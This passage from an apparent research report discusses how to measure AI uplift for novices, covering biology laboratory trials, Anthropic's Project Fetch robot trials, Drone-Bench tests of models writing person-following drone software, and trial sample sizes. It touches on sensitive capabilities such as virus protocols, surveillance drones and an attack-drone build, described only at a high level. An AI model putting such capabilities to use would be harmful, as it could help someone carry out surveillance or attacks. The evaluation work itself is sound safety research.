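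Fifty-seven people took part. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked through the written questions over two months and alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI reduces the effect of differences in ability, but ten people are still a small sample for a claim about novices in general. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most of them did a single long task, either with AI or without.

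Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On one test of practical virology, they scored 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for novices without AI and 22 percent for experts without AI. They beat the experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them.

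In the one set where AI did not help, the researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the central method. Participants scored 58 percent without AI and 53 percent with it, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper probably raised the baseline enough that AI could add little, but the evidence is weak because an error in the instructions also affected this set.

Models working alone often scored higher than the people who were using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while people with access to AI scored 25 percent. On another set, the scores were 61 and 42 percent. People scored higher than the best model on one set of general expert questions, 28 percent to 21, though a few of them had found questions from that set online.

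A trial with people therefore measures both how capable the model is and how well people use it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point about the laboratory trial, where 40 percent of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work. People with more practice using the model might get closer to what it can do alone. If so, a trial with inexperienced users underestimates what an experienced user could achieve, even one who knows no biology.

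### How both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could make something work in the laboratory. Finding the answer is only one step in that work, and the remaining steps limit how many more people succeed.

Having more time may also have narrowed the gap between the groups in the laboratory trial. The internet group had eight weeks to watch videos, make mistakes and start again, and more than half of them learned to grow cells. In the computer-based study, by contrast, the scores of people without AI hardly changed as they spent longer on a task. An advantage that is large on the first day may shrink if everyone has two months, although it would still help an actor in a hurry.

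Chance might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. With accuracy at 5 percent without AI, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a relative uplift of about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps the range of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so model quality doesn't explain the difference.

A survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT supports the same conclusion. Working scientists reported using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory, as Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

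The UK's AI Security Institute reported less reassuring results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, which is consistent with the large gains in other written tasks. The institute also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because five people in the Boston trial succeeded without any AI.

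### Trials of newer models

Companies release new models faster than anyone can run a trial like the one in Boston, which cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. It proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can repeat for each new model. That would work best for models that a company hosts itself, since the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

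The trials since February 2026, such as Gupta and colleagues' study of attack plans, have mostly tested writing. Anthropic lists two more in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In one, participants wrote a virology protocol. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that report, gives average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for a version of the model that worked as an agent. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, versus 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model was clearly more useful, but four critical failures could still ruin a real project.

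Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models give real help with making weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, concludes that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, treats Opus 5.5 as having the same level of ability. These judgements are based on a collection of tests and lead to stronger safeguards, but they do not measure how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory.

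A repeat of the Boston trial with current models would answer that. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such repeats as future work, and expected that the studies could find more uplift. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of people with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time and may now have corrected too far. The 5.2 percent figure is best read as a measurement of mid-2025 models, and is weak evidence of what novices could do with late-2026 models.

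### What carries over to robotics

Intermediate milestones are probably the most useful thing to borrow. An evaluator who asks beginners to make a drone inspect a building by itself may find that hardly anyone finishes. Recording who got the software running, who achieved a stable flight, who completed the route once and who could repeat it in a new building would show where help made a difference. The evaluator should choose the milestones before the trial starts and check what participants did at each one. A participant may download five navigation programs and fly with the wrong one, much as the Boston novices requested the right components but used others.

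Robotics evaluations can also use physical testing. Code that works in a simulator is like a right answer on a biology test, and the biology results give reason not to assume that the same gain will appear on a real machine. An evaluator could have the same people do the same task in a simulator and on a real machine. The difference between the two results would show how far to trust cheaper simulator tests of the next release.

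Long trials are expensive, but short ones can overstate or understate an assistant's effect. In a single afternoon, an assistant may seem to make a huge difference because the group without it has hardly had time to find the manual, or it may seem useless because nobody has had time to get past installation. Several weeks give people time to crash, repair and try again, as a real group would. Recording when each person succeeds would also show any time saved.

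Like biosecurity trials, robotics trials can also compare people using AI with the AI alone. If the AI does better alone, the people's results may reflect their inexperience with the tool more than the help it could give them.

### What does not carry over

The Boston researchers gave participants everything they needed, so the trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. That work is a serious obstacle in biology, so success in the trial would overstate a novice's chance of success outside it. Supplying a standard machine should distort a robotics trial less, because shops sell most of the hardware. It could still matter for groups under sanctions or with very little money, and a trial that replaces every broken drone for free would overstate their chance of success.

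Hands-on laboratory skill has no exact counterpart in robotics. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it is a weaker barrier than people think even in biology, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Robotics also has tacit skills, such as hearing that a motor is about to fail. But a hobbyist can buy a drone that already flies, and much of the remaining work is software, which an AI model can write and often test without human hands. A crash is also easier to notice than a contaminated dish of cells, so people may learn from their mistakes faster. The laboratory estimate of about 1.4 would therefore be a poor guess for a navigation task. It might be closer for manipulation, where contact with real objects causes much of the difficulty, but it would need testing there before use.

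The largest difference is in the outcome, because hardly anyone has made a working biological weapon and there is little real experience to check a trial against. Parry and colleagues could only ask forecasters to guess how a laboratory result would change the risk of an outbreak. If a future trial found that AI raised success from 5 to 25 percent, the median forecaster would put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. No one can verify that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk.

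A robotics evaluator can check test results against real use, and can choose a proxy task that a fair share of people complete without help. In the Boston trial, the same 153 people produced a much clearer result for growing cells, at which more than half of the internet group succeeded, than for the full sequence, which only five of them completed. The task must not be too easy either. If 90 percent of hobbyists can already fly the course, even an advance that lets everyone succeed can add only 10 percentage points, so the evaluator needs a harder course.

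## Running trials with people and robots

In a robotics uplift trial, an evaluator gives a research advance to some people, withholds it from others, and compares how well the two groups get a machine to do a harmless task. Few such trials exist, so much of the practical advice comes from other fields. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running AI uplift studies in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. In an RCT (randomised controlled trial), chance decides who gets the tool.

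Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a new AI assistant helps people who have built a hobby drone but never written flight software. The proxy task is to get a drone to autonomously inspect the outside of a building.

### Choosing the task

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, list five properties of a good proxy task, in order of importance. They had laboratory work in mind, but the list suits robots too:

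- The task is safe even when participants make likely mistakes.
- Few or no people can finish it without the tool.
- It resembles what the actor in question would do, with equipment that actor could get.
- It comes in segments, and people who fail one can still attempt the next.
- Its outcomes are measurements, such as the drone's distance from a wall, and do not depend on an observer's opinion.

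The advice to make the task nearly impossible without the tool is debatable. An easy task hides uplift, but the Boston laboratory trial showed that a very hard one does too. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making a task harder by limiting time or mislabelling materials. A time limit is reasonable for a drone trial, but planted faults could turn the trial into a test of how well people find them.

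Splitting the task into segments solves part of this problem. Someone who never achieves stable flight could receive a working flight program before moving on to route planning. All participants then attempt every segment, which gives the evaluator far more data on the later ones. Multiplying the segments' success rates together still needs care, because a person who needed help with one segment will probably do worse on the next than someone who completed it unaided.

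A single task also covers only one route to the goal. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others. An assistant that doesn't help with outdoor inspection, where satellite positioning works, might help a great deal indoors.

### Recruiting and randomising

Evaluators cannot recruit members of armed groups, so they use students, hobbyists or professionals whose motives and circumstances differ from those of real attackers. Cost can also force substitutions, as when one researcher who wanted to study lawyers used law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. These substitutions weaken external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks, machines and settings.

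Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. Someone who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one on the first day and much more after six months of practice. An evaluator can train everyone beforehand, or sort people by experience and randomise within each level so that neither group gets more of the practised users. A trial with trained users is closer to showing what people could do with the assistant in a few years, while a trial without training shows what they could do now. Paskov and colleagues report that readers often confuse the two.

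The evaluator also has to decide whether to randomise individuals or teams. If participants share a workshop, those with the assistant may pass on what they learn to those without it. Keeping participants apart prevents this and suits a study of people acting alone, but members of an armed group would work together. For a study of groups, the evaluator should randomly assign whole teams and count each team as one result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way participants influence one another.

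Two drones of the same model may not fly equally well. Randomly assigning the drones as well as the participants, or rotating the drones between groups, keeps researchers from blaming the assistant for poor results caused by a faulty motor.

### Keeping the tool away from the comparison group

Anyone in the control group with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, scheduling the groups at different times and monitoring use. Some let participants admit to cheating after the study without a penalty.

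Removing participants who cheated from the results can introduce a new error. If they cheated because they were stuck, the rest of the comparison group will do better than the whole group would have done without cheating, and the trial will understate uplift. Leaving them in also understates uplift if the chatbot helped them. Reporting the results both with and without them is safer.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as AI, since code editors completed lines automatically before chatbots existed, and many now include an assistant.

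The tool can change during a trial. After an unannounced update, one researcher saw a model start refusing requests it had previously accepted. An update makes the comparison unfair if only some participants get it. If everyone gets it on the same day, the comparison stays fair, but the trial measures a mixture of two versions. The evaluator should ask the developer to keep one version available throughout. With open robotics code, the evaluator can simply keep a copy.

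Participants will know whether they have the assistant, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. The people scoring the flights can work from recordings with the group labels removed, so that they don't know which participants had the assistant.

### Stating in advance what would count

Before the trial starts, the evaluator should write down the main outcome, the comparison, the analysis and the smallest gain that would matter. For the drone trial, the main outcome might be a complete inspection on two of three flights within four weeks, and the smallest gain that would matter might be ten percentage points. Stable flight, a planned route and one successful inspection would be milestones.

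The pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues shows why this matters. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. The result depends on which successes one counts:

| Definition of success | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every step at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
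| Completed every step within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Relative uplift is 3 by the first definition, 1.3 by the second and 1.5 by the third, so someone who chose the definition after seeing the results could report a tripling. Even that gap is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about half the time.

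*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a trial's final claim. The template includes the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison, the study period, and the estimated change with its confidence interval, along with a statement that any broader claim needs more evidence. The estimate is for the effect of being assigned the tool, so a participant who received the assistant but never opened it still counts in the assistant group.

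### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a trial with a real robot. In August 2025 the company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had the internet and its own knowledge. Each team had one day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program the team wrote, and finally with the robot acting by itself.

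The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to connect, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong information, gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection by lunchtime. After the team connected, one member kept trying to get usable data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and succeeded only near the end of the day.

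However, the team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position once it had a video feed. Its control program was clumsier to use, because it showed the operator occasional still images instead of live video like the Claude team's. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It had nearly solved position tracking in the same time as the other team, but its coordinates were flipped, and it tried a different approach before coming back to fix the error.

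These observations make it believable that Claude sped up the work, because the observers could see where the time went. The factor of two is much less certain. Members of a team share ideas, mistakes and one robot, so the trial had one result per group rather than four. If one team was better to begin with, random assignment had an even chance of giving it Claude. With only one team on each side, nobody can estimate how much teams would differ even without Claude, so the confidence interval in the guidelines' template would have to be left blank.

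The same issue affects a statistic in Anthropic's footnotes. Anthropic reported that the team without Claude expressed more negative emotion in its conversations, with a p-value of 0.0017. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Anthropic used a type of test that ranks results from lowest to highest. With four people on each team, such a test cannot give a p-value below about 0.02. The analysis must have treated units smaller than a person, such as stretches of conversation, as independent.

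Other problems bias the estimate in different directions. The organisers felt sorry for the team without Claude and gave it a hint about the connection, which probably made the measured uplift smaller. But all eight participants used Claude every day at work. The four who had to work without it said that this felt strange, and some felt that their coding skills had become less sharp. Their performance is therefore a poor baseline for people who never relied on AI, and Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less used to it.

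The teams also worked in the same room, and the Claude team's robot nearly ran into the other team's table after someone miscalculated how far it would walk. An organiser caught it and switched it off. Nobody was hurt, but the incident upset the other team and shows why a trial with moving machines needs someone ready to cut the power.

### The same tasks without people

In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The second report titled *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes this trial and gives the model's times as averages of three runs.

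| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks timed in the rerun | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model in August 2025, failed at these tasks when working alone. Like the team without Claude, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Within ten months, a newer model was about 19 times as fast as the team that had used Opus 4.1.

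The comparison with people is less exact. A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Plugging in the laptop may have solved part of the connection problem that had taken the human teams so much time. The model also skipped the tasks that required a handheld controller.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It positioned the robot behind the ball but controlled the push badly. People using the handheld controller had managed this after some practice by watching where the ball went and correcting each movement. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do so with more time and supporting software. The bottleneck for Opus 4.7 was controlling contact with a rolling object, whereas for the team without Claude it had been connecting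 to the hardware.

The rerun suggests that the 2025 estimate is out of date, since a user could now hand the connection work over to Opus 4.7 entirely. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody compared a person using Opus 4.7 with a person working without it. Being 38 times as fast as the team without Claude saves less than six hours, which is trivial in a year-long project. The help would matter far more to someone who would otherwise never get connected and give up, as the team without Claude might have done without the hint it was given.

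### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends on the baseline, the size of the gain, the threshold for a false alarm and the chance of detecting a real gain, called power. For two equal groups, a standard approximation for the number of people in each is:

n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the tool. The value of a is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05, which means a useless tool would appear to make a difference in 5 percent of trials. It is 2.81 for a threshold of 0.005, or one trial in 200. The value of b is 0.84 for 80 percent power.

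Suppose the assistant raises the success rate from 20 to 40 percent. At the 0.05 threshold, (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference is 0.04. The result is 78.4, so the trial needs 79 people per group. At the 0.005 threshold, it needs 134 per group.

| Rise in success rate | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
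| 5% to 10% | 432 | 733 |
| 20% to 30% | 291 | 493 |
| 20% to 40% | 79 | 134 |
| 20% to 60% | 20 | 34 |

A trial needs nearly four times as many people to detect a gain of 10 percentage points as to detect a gain of 20. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people split into two equal groups would have about a 65 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent at the 0.05 significance threshold, and about a 32 percent chance at 0.005. Gupta and colleagues list a laboratory study that found "no evidence of uplift", but it had only eight people, so its result rules out very little.

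Small trials can also produce inflated estimates. With 20 people per group and a true gain of 20 points, the observed gain would have to be about 28 points to pass the 0.05 threshold. Every such trial that passed would therefore overstate the gain, and anyone who read only those trials would overestimate it.

If teams are the unit, the numbers in the table refer to teams, not people. Project Fetch had two teams, but a trial in the same style would need 79 teams of four in each group, or 632 people in total, to detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent.

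To separate the effect of a robotics release from that of an AI assistant, evaluators need four groups, which receive the release, the assistant, both, or neither. In the earlier warehouse example, the navigation program added 20 points without the assistant and 45 with it. By the same kind of calculation, detecting that 25-point difference takes about 84 people per group, or 336 in total.

The number of robots limits how quickly a trial can run. If 158 participants share 20 drones and each person needs one for four weeks, the trial takes eight rounds, or 32 weeks. Each round should include people from both groups. Otherwise, winter weather or the release of better free software halfway through could affect one group more than the other.

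Measuring how long people take, instead of whether they succeed, can make a trial much smaller. If about two-thirds of people finish between half and twice the typical time, roughly 16 people per group are enough to detect a halving of that time at the 0.05 significance threshold, and 27 at 0.005. This works only if nearly everyone finishes, because a person who never succeeds has no finishing time. Measuring time would therefore suit an early milestone, such as connecting to the robot, better than the complete inspection.

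Companies could sometimes run trials without recruiting participants. Many release new tools in stages, and one of the researchers interviewed saw this as a missed opportunity to compare people who have a tool with people still waiting for it. A drone maker could send a new navigation feature first to a random half of the customers who develop software for its drones. The study would be cheap, but it would cover only the company's own customers and the tasks they were already doing.

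### Testing or describing

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines. It recommends the stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because the field is young and early false positives could set bad precedents. It also recommends that researchers report exact p-values and effect sizes, and call evidence "suggestive" or "strong" instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better.

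Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies, arguing that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that outcomes are too hard to measure. They want researchers instead to describe in detail what participants do at each step, including the number and type of their mistakes. They add that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

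In early sessions of their own pilot, an AI system that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The observers' descriptions captured this error, which a success rate would not have shown. The observers concluded that the interaction between AI, people and equipment is a likely point of failure, and therefore a possible place for safeguards. Project Fetch's most useful finding, how hard it was to connect to the hardware, also came from watching people work.

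The objection to testing is less convincing. Researchers randomise and recruit large groups to deal with differences between people, so those differences do not make a comparison meaningless. AI companies also need a definite answer, because they set thresholds at which they strengthen safeguards, and an evaluator cannot work out p₁ − p₀ from a description, however detailed.

Romero-Severson and colleagues want large studies. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the number of people in the group with AI should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1 percent, the group needs at least 100 people, which they think is enough to catch uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. But the chance that an attacker gives up is separate from the chance that the tool works. Even if both were 1 percent, a group of 100 would have only a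 63 percent chance of including at least one success. For a 95 percent chance, it would need 299 people.

They also propose running one or many large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find out which steps AI helps with. Researchers could then turn those steps into cheap simulated tests for each new model. Formal trials suit this plan because a pilot with ten people can show which steps are too easy, too hard or confusing, and a larger trial can then measure the gain from AI at the steps that matter.

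The 0.005 threshold makes false alarms rarer but real uplift easier to miss, which is a problem when the subject is a danger. At that threshold, a trial with 79 people per group would miss a rise from 20 to 40 percent half the time. An evaluator who then reported "no significant uplift" could wrongly reassure people, so for safety decisions the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than whether the result passed the threshold.

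Ruling out uplift requires a large trial, however. If an assistant has no effect on a 20 percent success rate, a trial needs about 252 people per group for an 80 percent chance that its 95 percent confidence interval will exclude a gain of ten percentage points. Most evaluators will not have that many participants, so they should state how large a gain their trial could not exclude.

### Attempts by single people

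Journalists and students have also made attempts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* describes a reporter's attempt in 2026 to build an autonomous attack drone with help from commercial chatbots, using chalk in place of explosives. He struggled with the hardware for months, but the software for recognising and tracking a target took him one day. He eventually flew the drone by remote control. On its first autonomous flight, it followed its route and then crashed.

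We can learn very little about uplift from this attempt. No comparable person tried without AI. The reporter also hired several human experts, so even a success would not have shown what the chatbots contributed. And one failure is compatible with almost any success rate, since it excludes only rates above 95 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

The account is more useful for showing where the difficulty was. Chatbots gave him quick help with code but much less with physical problems, such as a wire in the wrong place. But he was assembling a machine from separate parts, so his months of trouble are poor evidence about someone who starts with a working machine. The article also reports no flight test of the tracking software, so the fast day's work shows progress on a bench but not whether the software is reliable in the field.

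MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a similar case. A US Air Force cadet who had never programmed spent three months using chatbots to write a battlefield application. He wanted it to include target recognition and autonomous strikes, but he ended up with a prototype for processing documents. Learning to work around the chatbots' limits took most of the time, and he did not notice that the finished program was sending its documents to an outside AI model. There was again no one to compare him with, and he mostly used ordinary chat windows instead of the coding agents that have since become standard, so the case is a poor guide to what a beginner could do in late 2026.

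OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* summarizes an NBC News story from August 2026, which reported that software written by publicly available AI models flew a cheap drone indoors and used facial recognition to follow a person. The summary attributes this to "a new evaluation", and the task closely resembles Drone-Bench, the test of AI models that Anthropic and Andon Labs described in *Project Pilot*. The two are probably the same work, in which case treating the story as separate evidence would count one result twice. Either way, showing that a model can write such software does not establish how many people could get it to do so, or how many could have managed without it.

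Reporters' attempts are also a selected sample, because a spectacular success or an entertaining failure is more likely to be published than a month of partial progress. One success can disprove a claim that something is impossible for a beginner, but we can't calculate a success rate from published stories because nobody knows how many people tried.

### The missing weapons trial

No published controlled trial appears to have had people attempt weapon-relevant robotics tasks with and without a given advance. Gupta and colleagues' list of human trials from 2023 to 2026 covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Project Fetch had people, a robot and random assignment, but its task was to fetch a ball. Anthropic's September 2026 tests used weapon-relevant tasks, but AI models did them alone in a simulator.

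Anthropic regards those results as a lower bound, because a motivated person would also have the internet, existing code and real test flights. This is plausible for a skilled user but less certain for a beginner, since models working alone often outscored the people using them in the computer-based biology study. Finding out whether the results are a lower bound would require a trial with people.

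Unpublished trials may exist. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons, and a military that tested its own engineers would have little reason to publish the results. A public trial of the real task would have to train its participants in weapons work and might reveal which methods succeed. Open trials should probably go no further than harmless tasks that need the same navigation and control skills.

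## Testing AI models alone on drones and robots

An evaluator can also have an AI model do the whole job without human help, as Anthropic did in the second Project Fetch trial. A solo test takes hours or days, so the evaluator can repeat it for every new model, which is impractical with a long trial with human participants. Solo tests suit an evaluator who needs a quick answer about a release, wants to follow a trend, or expects users to hand the entire task to the model. They also avoid training anyone in a risky skill.

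The result is the model's own success rate, which is not uplift. To estimate uplift, the evaluator needs two more numbers for each actor class. One is the baseline, p₀. The other is the share of people who could get the model working, which means connecting it to a machine, giving it a sensible instruction and noticing whether it has succeeded. A rough estimate is then:

absolute uplift ≈ (share who can use the model × model's success rate) − p₀

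Suppose a model completes an inspection flight in 60 percent of its attempts. If half of beginners could set up the model, about 30 percent of beginners would complete the flight with it. If 1 percent succeed without the model, the uplift is 29 percentage points. Professional engineers who already succeed 90 percent of the time would not succeed more often by handing the whole flight to the model, though it might save them some work.

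Testing a model alone can underestimate uplift, because a person may be able to supply the one piece the model lacks. Together they then succeed at a task the model always fails alone.

### Drone-Bench

The most relevant published test of AI models working alone is Drone-Bench. Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI models, built it in consultation with Anthropic, and the two companies described it in July 2026. An AI agent has to write software that makes a small drone find a particular person in an office, using a reference photo, and then follow them. Both rescuers and people carrying out unlawful surveillance could use this skill. Andon Labs ran the tests and Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, which makes it less likely that Anthropic trained its models for the tests.

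Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks:

| Sub-task | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | How accurately the software maps the office from video |
| Localize | How well it works out where the drone is on the map |
| Navigate | Whether the drone gets from one room to another |
| Detect | Whether it picks out the right person in the video |
| Follow | How steadily it stays with that person as they move |

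It reproduced each one in a simulator, so that it could run many attempts without setting up a real flight each time.

A model passes a sub-task if it does at least as well as a human-AI baseline set by Andon's staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists. The staff wrote their own software for each sub-task with the help of coding agents, and flew the complete task successfully. The baseline represents a reasonable effort with current tools. Anthropic describes it as neither the least that unaided people can do nor the most that people and AI could achieve together.

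Andon tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. They were best at detecting and following the person, and worst at mapping the office and finding the drone's position. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, beat the baseline on every sub-task except mapping, where the best score was about 47 percent of the baseline.

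Andon then put Fable 5's software on the real drone. It detected and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline software, but it couldn't fly the drone from room to room. Errors in its map led to errors in its estimates of the drone's position and then in its route, and it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the drone into it. Fable 5 had passed localization and navigation as separate sub-tasks, presumably because each test started from accurate inputs. Passing all five sub-tasks separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the software will work when they are combined.

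Scoring each sub-task separately shows how close a model is to completing the whole task. If a model succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of four steps and 5 percent at the fifth, it completes all five about 3 percent of the time. If its success rate on the fifth step rises to 90 percent, the overall rate rises to 59 percent. Without sub-task scores, an evaluator would see a sudden leap and would not have known beforehand that only one obstacle remained. Anthropic predicted in July that success on the complete task would suddenly be within reach once a model could map the office.

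*Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reported on 21 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass Drone-Bench, beating the AI-assisted human on all five sub-tasks. These include mapping, the one sub-task no model had passed about two months earlier, so July's finding that mapping holds models back is out of date.

The bottleneck may also have come partly from how Andon divided the job. In the LessWrong discussion *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a reader objected that a person looking for someone would not map the building first, but would start walking and avoid obstacles as they appeared. Andon replied that it had tried letting models steer the drone one move at a time, but this was too slow to follow anyone and the models were very bad at it. That answers only part of the objection,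 because a model could also write software that explores as it goes. If an easier method exists, a low mapping score would make models look further from success than they were.

Josh Holder's *DroneBench* (2026) is a separate test with a similar name. It has four programming tasks, including one in which the agent must work out how to control a system it knows nothing about. Recent models score above 50 percent. A result from one benchmark should not count as confirmation of a result from the other.

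### Best runs and average runs

Models' performance varies between runs. Over ten simulated runs per sub-task, the best models reached the Drone-Bench baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks, but even Fable 5's average result reached it on only three. Models achieved this consistency about six months after one first beat the baseline in a single run. If GPT-6 Astra's pass is based on its best runs and the same lag applies, models would pass consistently from about March 2027.

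Scoring by the best run can make a weak model look strong. For example, if a model has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five independent sub-tasks in any one run, ten tries at each give it an 89 percent chance of passing a given sub-task at least once, and a 57 percent chance of passing every one at least once. Its chance of passing all five in a single run is 0.03 percent.

Even so, the best runs matter here because the model is writing software. Someone who gets one good program can copy it and use it indefinitely, and the nine bad ones are easy to discard if a simulator exposes their faults. A patient user who can tell good software from bad will get results close to the model's best run, while one who accepts the first program, or finds each fault by crashing a drone, will get something closer to the average. The people who set the baseline presumably also discarded versions that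 failed, so comparing their finished software with a model's best run is not obviously unfair.

An uplift estimate needs the share of runs that pass, not the best or average score. A model whose average score equals the baseline might fall short of it in half of its runs, or in one very bad run out of ten. Evaluators already have the individual results and could easily publish this share. Ten runs give only a rough figure, though. Even if all ten pass, the true pass rate could be as low as 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

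### How the model controls the robot

In Drone-Bench, the model writes a program before the flight, and that program flies the drone. In other tests, the model chooses every movement itself. The same model can appear competent in one setup and incapable in the other.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) directly compared several ways for AI models to control robots. It tested twelve models on simulated robots, including a four-legged machine, a humanoid and a robot arm, and reported some informal runs on a real four-legged robot. Depending on the test, a model commanded the motors or the gripper directly, wrote a control program, trained a new controller by trial and error, or supervised an existing controller that handled the details of movement.

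The models mostly failed at controlling robots directly. On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, they moved the arm step by step and completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of attempts, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best at 11 out of 200. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Several models wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. But in tests where it sometimes started on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

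Small aids made a large difference. When the models could move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to get the identity and distance of the object at that point, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent. A compass reading helped every model steer the four-legged robot. Coloured depth images hardly helped, although they contain far more information. An evaluator who had tested only the plain version would have missed most of what Mythos Preview could do on those tasks, and would have had little reason to guess that a cursor would help.

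Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robotic system. That is true of the system, but the added capability may not come from the language model. In one experiment, each language model supervised a vision-language-action model that proposed arm movements, and could accept, change or replace every proposal. All the language models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly. But on standard tasks, every combination did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the supervisors overrode good proposals. Adding a language model would therefore have given negative uplift on those tasks to someone who already had the vision-language-action model.

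The result was different on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model never completed alone. Several supervisors sometimes succeeded, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. The size of the gain is uncertain because each model had only 36 attempts, but the result shows why evaluators should test the parts both separately and together, on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

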